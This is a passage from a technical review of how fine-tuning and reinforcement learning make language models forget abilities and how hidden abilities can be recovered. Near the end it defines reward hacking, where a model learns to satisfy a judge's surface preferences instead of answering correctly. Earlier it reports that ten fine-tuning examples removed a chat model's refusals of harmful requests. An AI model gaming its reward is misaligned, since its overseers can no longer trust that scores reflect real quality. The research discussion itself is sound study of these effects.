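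For the recovery test, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, fine-tuned each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the final one reached 96%. The facts in the test half never appeared in the retraining half, so retraining could teach the model how to answer such questions but not which university a person had attended. Guessing would have achieved little because there were 300 possible universities and 100 possible majors.

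Zheng and colleagues call it spurious forgetting when performance on a task falls but training on data that contain none of the tested knowledge restores it. They attribute the fall to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematical skill, which seemed lost after further fine-tuning but returned after training on answer format alone.

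If accuracy stays low after brief retraining, the ability may be erased, but the retraining may also have been too short or used unsuitable data. Repeating the test with more steps shows how much training it takes to recover the ability compared with learning it originally.

### Why many facts can disappear together

Palit and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain how 150 training steps disable tens of thousands of facts without destroying them. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. The possible answers to each question were split between the groups, so that people in A and B came from different sets of cities, for example. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's sets.

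Recall of B stayed mostly intact. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The facts about A never reappeared in training, so the recovery means they must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

To separate the two processes, Palit and colleagues looked at the scores (logits) that the model gives to each possible next token. For an old fact $a$, they split the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

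$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the list of scores at step $t$, $c(t)$ is the average change over all the old facts about the same attribute, and $v_a(t)$ is the part specific to that fact. When the researchers subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. Early in fine-tuning, every update pushes probability towards the answers that the new facts use, and this push affects questions about old facts too. The new answers then score higher than the old ones, but the order of the old answers relative to each other hardly changes. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push begins to interfere with them, so training partly reverses it. The fact-specific changes keep accumulating and gradually erase the old knowledge.

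The same pattern appeared in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, when Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented people. When they used real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts never recovered during training. But they restored most of those facts by removing from each weight matrix's update the single direction in which the matrix had changed most. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the facts that seemed permanently lost had therefore only been hidden too.

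These results come from supervised training on facts. A similar shared shift might occur in reinforcement learning, where rewarded answers often follow one template, but Palit and colleagues did not test that. They also found that a higher learning rate made the collapse worse, so such a run may seem to have destroyed more than it has.

### Drawing many samples

A hidden ability may still show up now and then. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct is

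$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@$k$ is the average over its questions, and pass@1 is the ordinary accuracy of a single sampled answer.

| Chance that one answer is correct | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |

If training cuts the success rate on a question from 90% to 2%, pass@1 falls by the same amount, but pass@256 stays above 99%. A high pass@$k$ therefore suggests that the ability is only hidden, unless the questions have few possible answers. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. A score of zero doesn't prove that the ability is erased, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%.

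Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@$k$ for large $k$. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this decline to argue that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond the original model's. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this inference in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

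Their explanation starts from how much pass@$k$ gains when $p$ rises slightly, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Each problem had eight rollouts. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the answers that the policy already favours. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. (GRPO would get no signal from such problems, so this requires a penalty for wrong answers that doesn't depend on comparing them within a group.)

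They also followed individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. The fall in pass@256 is therefore a net figure and can hide new abilities. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, though, because a model with a steady 0.3% success rate on a problem will solve it at least once in 256 attempts only about half the time.

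The decline isn't universal either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained OLMo-2-1B with reinforcement learning on school mathematics and saw pass@1 rise from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. This is weak evidence because the pass@256 test used 128 problems, so the gain is only about three problems. Their first checkpoint was also 200 steps into the run, so they would have missed any earlier narrowing. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replaying a model's earlier successful answers during training preserved more of its pass@$k$ at large $k$, so at least part of the decline is preventable.

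Yuan and colleagues make a good case that a falling pass@$k$ doesn't rule out new abilities. But it is unclear whether the model has lost the ability to solve the problems it stopped solving, since it might still be able to finish a solution that it almost never begins.

### Supplying the start of an answer

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, one can write 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure coverage, the share of all valid solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. Both solutions above begin with "4 ×" and belong to the same family. The probability of solving a problem through family $b$ is then

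$$\pi_\theta(\text{solve via }b\mid x)=\pi_\theta(b\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(\text{valid completion}\mid x,b)$$

where the first factor is the chance of starting in that family and the second is the chance of finishing correctly from there. Training could reduce either factor, and supplying the opening "Let me try: 4 *" measures the second one directly.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and studied a public series of GRPO checkpoints from the chat version of that model. The table compares an early and a late checkpoint from each run. The last two rows give the share of attempts that ended in a valid solution from a family the researchers had chosen.

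| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.051 | 0.285 | 0.121 | 0.429 |
| pass@256 | 0.596 | 0.385 | 0.750 | 0.621 |
| Coverage | 0.337 | 0.111 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Chosen family, no opening supplied | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| Chosen family, opening supplied | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.131 | 0.188 |

In the PPO run, coverage fell by two thirds while single-attempt accuracy rose more than fivefold. Supplying the opening raised the late model's completion rate from 0.018 to 0.212, also above the early model's rate with the same help. The model had become better at finishing solutions in these families even as its range of openings narrowed. Token probabilities are consistent with this. Between steps 25 and 275, the log-probability of valid solutions fell by 4.50 nats per token up to the first operation (a factor of about 90 in probability)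 and by only 0.28 nats per token after it.

At a rate of 0.212, the model still failed nearly four times out of five. Some successes were luck, since about 7% of the ways to continue from a supplied opening reach the target. The result is much clearer for 28 families that the early model had used regularly and the late model never chose in 320 attempts. With the opening supplied, the late model completed these at a rate of 0.529, compared with 0.475 for the early model and 0.115 by chance. For a broader set of 276 families that the late model never chose, the rate was only 0.087. Zhou and Li conclude that recoverability is "graded rather than binary", so some abilities lie between hidden and erased.

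Their results also show that a failed sampling test can be misleading. The PPO model failed 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. When the researchers added a retry with a workable opening to its failed attempts, it found a valid solution 22.7% of the time. A retry with no opening succeeded 11.7% of the time, so about half of the recovery came from the prompt to try again. The grader couldn't read any of the late model's answers to these problems in ordinary sampling, so part of the apparent loss was a formatting problem.

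The opening supplied to the model should not contain the plan for the rest of the answer. Zhou and Li took the model's own successful reasoning and cut it off just after the first operation of the final answer. The model completed 99.9% of these openings, because the reasoning had already worked out the solution. In a test of kettle advice, "To descale a kettle, start by" would be a fair opening, but "Fill the kettle with vinegar and" would give away the method.

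The PPO run used only one rollout per problem and no KL penalty, which may have made the narrowing unusually severe. Countdown solutions are also very short. On two ordinary mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the original model had used but the trained model had abandoned. It then finished correctly 85% and 71% of the time. All these tests concern the target task, and the results could differ for general question answering.

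### Mixing in earlier weights

A team that has saved earlier checkpoints can average their weights with the final ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{late}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{early}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the early weights. Zhou and Li did this for layers 20 to 28 of the PPO model, with step 50 as the early checkpoint. On 100 held-out problems, coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, a gain of 37%. Pass@1 was 0.305 instead of 0.278, a difference that could be chance. The mixture was therefore at least roughly as accurate as the late model and more varied, but it recovered only a small part of the lost coverage. Asking the late model for a different method raised coverage by just 0.014.

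Averaging the early and late weights is more useful for repairing the model than for diagnosing it, because the early weights supply the ability. At $\lambda=1$ the mixture is the early model. A successful mixture shows that one network can have both the old ability and the new gains, but it doesn't show that the late model had retained the old ability.

A failed mixture doesn't show that the ability is gone, either. Zheng and colleagues tried a related method in their experiment with invented people, subtracting part of the weight change that the new task had caused. Among settings that kept accuracy on the new task above 99%, the best brought accuracy on the old questions back to only 22.6%. Yet brief retraining had shown that the same kind of model still held about 96% of the old facts. Palit and colleagues' edit is stronger evidence because it had a random control and, at the same accuracy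 on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one.

### Whether the test taught the ability again

Any recovery test that trains the model or adds information to the prompt might teach the ability from scratch. The control is to apply the same intervention to a model that never had the ability. If that model improves as much and as quickly, the test shows only that the ability is easy to learn.

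Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey absolutely, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. The safety training might have survived the first fine-tuning, but ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. The experiment with invented people avoids this ambiguity because its retraining data didn't contain the tested facts.

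*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) uses a stricter design, comparing how quickly a model relearns associations it was once taught with how quickly it learns matched associations it was never taught. The model learned the old associations faster in every run. Extra practice with those particular questions could have explained this, so the study included a third group of associations, for which the model had first been taught a different answer to the same kind of question. The model learned these no faster than the untaught ones, which suggests that a trace of the specific association had survived.

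Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability was erased. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted, and then retrained it on the original. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the deleted rules took to return. At the simplest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. If an ability was very quick to learn originally, retraining time is a poor measure of whether any of it survived.

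The objection also applies when reinforcement learning itself seems to repair a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, using 361 configurations that varied the type, position and share of deliberate errors. After training on clean solutions, the model got at least one of two attempts right on 43.61% of test problems, compared with an average of 13.80% when every solution contained errors. GRPO then raised the average at every level of corruption to about 60%, within half a percentage point of the model that had started from clean solutions.

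The model's recovery does not show that the bad solutions had only hidden its mathematical ability, because GRPO could have taught much of that ability. GRPO trained on thousands of problems until accuracy levelled off, which is too much training for a recovery test. Each run took an estimated 2.85 GPU-hours, compared with 1.92 for the supervised training that did the damage. Without any supervised stage, GRPO reached only 35.00% accuracy, so even corrupted solutions taught something useful, probably the expected format. The results show, at least for one small model and one dataset, that a model with very poor accuracy can still learn from a good reward, so low accuracy at the start of a run is not enough to explain why reinforcement learning failed.

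Pretraining covers a little of almost everything, so it is hard to find a model that never had the ability to answer general questions to use as a control. Before reinforcement learning, a team can create a control by teaching the original model a set of invented facts and holding back a matched set. If the fine-tuned model later fails on the first set, the team can retrain it briefly on both and see whether it recovers the old facts faster than it learns the new ones. For coherence, the control could be a base model that has never learned to chat. The team could train both this model and the damaged one on a few good answers about cooking, then test them on questions about tax. If the base model becomes coherent just as quickly, the damaged model's recovery is not evidence that it had kept the ability.

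## Whether drift from the original model causes forgetting

The usual explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning is that training a model on its own samples keeps its outputs closer to the original model's. On this account, a model forgets more the further its outputs move from the original's, as measured by KL divergence on the target task. Good evidence supports the protective effect of training on a model's own samples. But a model can stay close to the original on the target task and still change elsewhere, so a low KL divergence in the training log doesn't rule out forgetting as the cause of bad answers.

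### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO runs used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. Because a single run's results depend on its learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, the unrelated scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in the unrelated scores.

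*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two families of models. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle, and measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table show win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat requests. Before training, the Llama model they trained won 41.6% of these comparisons and the Qwen model won 36.5%.

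| Model and target task | Target gain, supervised | Target gain, GRPO | Drop elsewhere, supervised | Drop elsewhere, GRPO | Chat wins, supervised | Chat wins, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 | 11.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
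| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

The chat scores, which are the closest to general question answering, fell by at most 1.9 points after reinforcement learning. Benchmarks can understate damage. Supervised fine-tuning on IFEval lowered Qwen's scores by 5.6 points on the other tasks but by 14 points in chat.

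In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B models only on mathematics. The models trained with reinforcement learning did well in other domains, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities. Huan and colleagues emphasise that supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' internal representations and output probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs stayed closer to the original model's after reinforcement learning (similarity of 0.94) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.56). But they argue that the change in the model's outputs determines forgetting.

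### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the classifier on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

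KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same curve fitted both training methods. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

This divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the reverse of the one in the training penalty. It is large when the policy stops giving answers that the original model gave. If the policy stops giving one of two equally likely good answers, this divergence is infinite, while the penalty's version is only 0.69. In the image classifier, the direction made little difference, since the penalty's version still explained 93% of the variation.

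This correlation could arise because more aggressive training increases both divergence and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues manipulated divergence directly. For each digit, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, then used labels drawn from it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, in the classifier, closeness to the original network matters more than the training algorithm. Nobody can calculate the equivalent distribution for open-ended text, so there is no equally direct test in language models.

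Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in language models. Across methods and tasks on their smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO always had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on a given task. But when they compared supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers with supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers, the version with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six comparisons.

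No single level of divergence was safe across tasks either. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama 3.2 1B without lowering its scores on other tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the model's own MMLU answers produced a divergence of 39.3 and lowered those scores by 34.6 points. A team can use target-task divergence to compare runs on the same task, but a low value doesn't prove that a run was harmless.

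### Why training on the model's own samples helps

Suppose the original model gives correct answer A to a question 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If we keep only the correct samples, A makes up 75% of them and B 25%. This new distribution has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.4)=0.92$ from the original, and no distribution that is always correct can be closer. Supervised fine-tuning on written answers that all happen to be B could make the model just as accurate, but at a divergence of 2.30. In general, any distribution $q$ that is always correct satisfies

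$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\log p$$

where $p$ is the original model's success rate. The first term is zero if $q$ keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, so the smallest possible divergence is $-\log p$.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original model. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real run will stay close. The formula also shows that a model must move further to master unfamiliar tasks. A model that starts with a 40% success rate must diverge by at least 0.92 to become always correct, while one that starts at 3.5% must diverge by at least 3.35.

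Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in more than where their samples come from. GRPO, for example, also lowers the probability of wrong answers, so both teams tried to isolate what causes the difference in forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained only on correct answers sampled from the current policy, which caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on fixed sets of right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't explain the difference.

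Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and ran it without an advantage estimate. REINFORCE learned less but still forgot much less than supervised fine-tuning, with a drop of at most 7.7 points.

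The samples have to be recent. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they generated correct answers once, from the original model, and fine-tuned on them for two epochs. This is surprising because the original model's correct answers, in their original proportions, are the closest target in the formula above. But repeated training on a small fixed sample can move a model far from the distribution that produced the sample. For Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, training on the fixed answers ended at a divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting, so a team may not need to generate new samples at every step.

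Chen and colleagues also used a simple simulation to show when this protection fails. They represented a model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one that had to move to a new target. Training on the model's own samples moved the second hump and left the old one almost intact, while training on samples from the target reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. When they placed the target further away, training on the model's own samples began to damage the old hump too. When the model started with only one hump, training on its own samples caused slightly more forgetting than training on target samples (0.70 compared with 0.64), because the model had to leave its old position to reach the new one. A language model is much more complicated than either curve, but the simulation gives another reason to expect more forgetting on unfamiliar tasks.

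### Drift on other prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the KL penalty measures drift only on prompts from the target task, whereas forgetting results from changes in the model's behaviour on other prompts. Drift on mathematics prompts indicates drift on questions about kettles only if training changes the model's behaviour on both in similar ways.

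They derive a limit on forgetting from the divergence on the old task. If $\eta(\pi)$ is a model's average score on that task, then

$$\big|\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\eta(\pi_\theta)\big|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible difference in score between two answers to the same question, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token along the original model's answers, with the original model's distribution as the first argument. The bound holds because the change in average score is at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two models assign to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers, and this divergence is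 $H$ times the per-token average.

For answers scored 0 or 1 and at most 200 tokens long, a divergence of 0.0005 per token allows the average score to drop by up to 0.22. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because the average can't drop by more than 1. Guaranteeing a drop of no more than 0.05 would require a divergence below 0.000025 per token. The limit is looser for longer answers.

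The bound proves that a model can't get worse at a task without drifting on it. It doesn't prove that drift causes harm, because a model can rephrase all its answers, and so drift a long way, while remaining just as accurate. Drift on the task is still the more relevant quantity to measure, and measuring it requires no answer key. A team can have the original model answer a few hundred ordinary questions, then calculate the average drop in log-probability per token when the trained model scores those same answers. If the drop is close to zero, the two models are likely to answer similarly. If it is large, the team still needs to check whether the new answers are worse.

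To test for forgetting, Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models (which take both images and text) on five tasks in sequence. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones in pretraining, which could make the abilities those older datasets test easier to retain. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens.

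| Method | Average accuracy just after each task (%) | Average accuracy at the end (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

Reinforcement learning caused forgetting, but less than supervised fine-tuning did. After GRPO without a KL penalty, the model ended with 15.3% accuracy on a navigation task, below its 20.8% before any training. On eleven outside benchmarks, the average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention across model sizes. For this model, though, the penalty reduced the fall from 10.9 points to 6.5, so measuring drift on the target task may be a useful but imperfect safeguard.

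### Severe losses on single benchmarks

Kumar and colleagues reported the largest losses. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 600 steps on one task at a time: finding a path through a grid, answering questions from medical textbooks, or solving visual puzzles. They then tested each model on ten other benchmarks.

| Model, task and method | Target accuracy (%) | Average change elsewhere | Worst change |
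|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, medical, GRPO without weight decay | 49.4 → 99.8 | −36% | −67.4% |
| 2B, navigation, GRPO with weight decay | 3.5 → 70.8 | +0.4% | −40.5% |
| 4B, navigation, GRPO with weight decay | 27.6 → 93.4 | +8.5% | −1.2% |

In all three runs the worst result was on CountBenchQA, which tests counting objects in pictures. All ten benchmarks fell in the run with the 67% loss, so any average would have revealed the problem, although the abstract describes losses of up to 67% as hidden behind flat averages. The 2B navigation run is a better example of a hidden loss, because gains in mathematics and general visual questions cancelled out the loss in counting. Of the 68 runs that had learned their target task well enough to compare, 20 lost more than 20% on some benchmark while their average change was better than −5%.

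In the most severe case, the model's reasoning remained fluent and well structured but no longer matched the image. Kumar and colleagues describe models that invented objects, jumped to an answer, or stopped checking their work. This is mainly a loss of correctness, because a judge that reads only the text could give such an answer a high coherence score.

Some of the trained models also answered unrelated tasks in a new format. On a benchmark for locating items on a screen, several models trained on navigation began to reason step by step instead of answering directly. Between 5% and 22% of their answers were then cut off at 256 tokens, which explains some of the drop in accuracy. For the model trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 48.0%, about twice as much as truncation could explain.

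Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, also contributes to forgetting. Their results don't support this well. The 2B medical run that lost 67.4% had no weight decay, and the corresponding run with weight decay lost 31.4%. Across the nine combinations of model size and task, GRPO's worst loss was smaller with weight decay in six, larger in two, and almost identical in one. In one of the two exceptions, the run without weight decay had learned much less of the target task. Most of these are single runs, so they don't show that weight decay protects a model either.

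Unfamiliarity explains some of the results. The 2B model started out solving only 3.5% of navigation problems and forgot a great deal, while the 4B model started at 27.6% and forgot almost nothing. But the 8B model started at 28.7% and lost 15% on its worst benchmark. The 2B model also had the worst collapse after training on medical questions, even though it already answered 49.4% of them correctly and could in principle have become perfect at a divergence from the original model of only about 0.7. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between starting ability (above chance) and retention was 0.395. This corresponds to only 16% of the variation and could easily be chance with nine points, although Kumar and colleagues call it strong.

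They propose that the medical task was harmful because models can memorise its answers. Supervised fine-tuning reached at least 95% on that task at every size but only 4% to 58% on navigation. The explanation fits the contrast between the two tasks, but they developed it after seeing the results and didn't test it on a new task.

### Penalising drift on other inputs

If drift on other prompts causes forgetting, penalising drift on those prompts should prevent forgetting better than penalising it on the target task. Kumar and colleagues tested penalties on several kinds of input, which they call anchors, including sequences of random tokens. For each anchor, they recorded the original model's next-token predictions and penalised the trained model for departing from them. The table compares penalties for the 2B model trained on navigation.

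| Penalty | Inputs for the penalty | Navigation accuracy (%) | Worst change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GSPO) | None | 78.7 | −27.9% |
| KL divergence (GRPO) | Navigation prompts | 75.7 | −33.2% |
| KL divergence | Random tokens | 84.2 | −14.5% |
| Weighted KL divergence | Random tokens | 91.9 | −5.8% |
| Weighted embedding distance | Real images and text | 85.7 | −14.1% |
| Weighted embedding distance | Random tokens | 87.0 | −3.5% |

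This is the most direct evidence that the location of the drift matters. Even a plain KL penalty on random tokens halved the worst loss, whereas one on the target navigation prompts didn't reduce it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the navigation-prompt run used GRPO instead of GSPO. Plain GRPO with weight decay lost 40.5%, so the penalty may have helped a little in that run.

The embedding distance in the last two rows is

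$$\Big\|\sum_v\big(\pi_\theta(v\mid c)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid c)\big)\,\phi(v)\Big\|^2$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $\phi(v)$ is the vector that represents token $v$ inside the model, scaled by a constant. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so replacing a word with a near-synonym costs little, while KL divergence treats all tokens as unrelated. The weights emphasise positions where the original model was choosing between a few plausible tokens.

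With 1,280 random sequences of 2,048 tokens, this method kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1% in all nine combinations of size and task. Adding the anchors to GSPO reduced the worst loss from 43.1% to 5.1% in InternVL3.5-1B and from 48.0% to 3.6% in Gemma 4 E2B, two models from other developers. The ranking of methods stayed the same across three random seeds for the 2B navigation runs. The anchors add about 11% to the time per training step.

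Penalising drift on random tokens can protect useful abilities because the same weights process random tokens and real questions. A weight change that alters answers to real questions will often alter predictions on random tokens too. Kumar and colleagues define a coefficient $\kappa$ that measures how much more sensitive an ability can be than the anchors to the same change in the weights. If the penalty keeps drift on the anchors to $\varepsilon$, drift on that ability is at most about $\kappa\varepsilon$. When training changes an ability without changing predictions on the anchors, $\kappa$ is infinite and the anchors offer no protection. Random anchors also can't resolve the conflict when the target task requires the model to change the behaviour that the team wants to keep.

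Real data can protect specific abilities better than random data. In tests on six additional benchmarks, the loss in text recognition was 0.9% with real anchors and 7.4% with random ones. Real anchors did worse than random ones on diagrams, which the real data didn't cover. Random anchors are useful when a team doesn't know which abilities the model might lose.

Replay, in which the model continues to practise other tasks during training, is a more familiar alternative. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that open reasoning models had lost some perception and faithfulness, and makes the same objection to KL penalties on the target task. Its method, RECAP, mixes general tasks into reinforcement learning and, during the run, shifts weight from objectives that have levelled off to those that are lagging or unstable. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion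 parameters, RECAP preserved general abilities and improved reasoning. Replay requires suitable data and rewards for every ability a team wants the model to practise, which is a serious limitation for something as broad as answering ordinary questions.

After each task, Luo and colleagues instead find the weights that moved most and penalise further changes to them. Over their sequence of five tasks, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Penalising changes to randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as using no penalty. But when Kumar and colleagues adapted the method to a single task by splitting each run into three parts, performance fell by up to 64.7% on one benchmark. The method can't protect any weights until the first task or part is finished, so it is a poor fit for a team that runs reinforcement learning once.

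### Text-only models forget less

Most of the severe losses come from vision-language models. Kumar and colleagues also trained four small text-only models on multiplication, medical terminology or writing search queries, and none lost more than 7.2% on any held-out benchmark. Longer training didn't increase the loss for one model trained on multiplication, which had lost 2.4% on its worst benchmark after 1,920 steps and 0.9% after 5,376. Another model raised its score on medical terminology from 40% to 80% and lost at most 6.2% elsewhere, so the small losses weren't always because the model had learned little.

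These results agree with those of Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who also used text-only language models. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Reinforcement learning does relatively little damage to text models on fairly familiar tasks, but can do a lot to vision-language models on unfamiliar ones. The vision-language experiments both added images and used less familiar tasks, so it remains unclear how much each contributes to the difference.

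Text models can forget too. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a series of domains, and it lost almost 9 points in mathematics over the last two stages of training. Kumar and colleagues deliberately caused larger losses by rewarding behaviour that contradicted what a model had learned. After they trained a model on arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, its score on ordinary school mathematics fell from 25.5% to 13.8%. Training on multiple-choice questions whose answer was always "D" made a model favour that letter on MMLU.

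A text model trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary school mathematics would probably lose a few points on some benchmarks, and its chat answers may not get noticeably worse. If it now rambles off topic, the cause is more likely to be a reward that favoured bad answers or a training run that became unstable than ordinary drift from the original model.

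## Rewards that favour worse answers

A reward can clearly separate rollouts and still favour the worse ones. Training then raises the measured reward while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a judge model gives high scores to answers with tidy headings and a confident last line, a model trained on those scores will produce both, whether or not the rest of the answer is correct.

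*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

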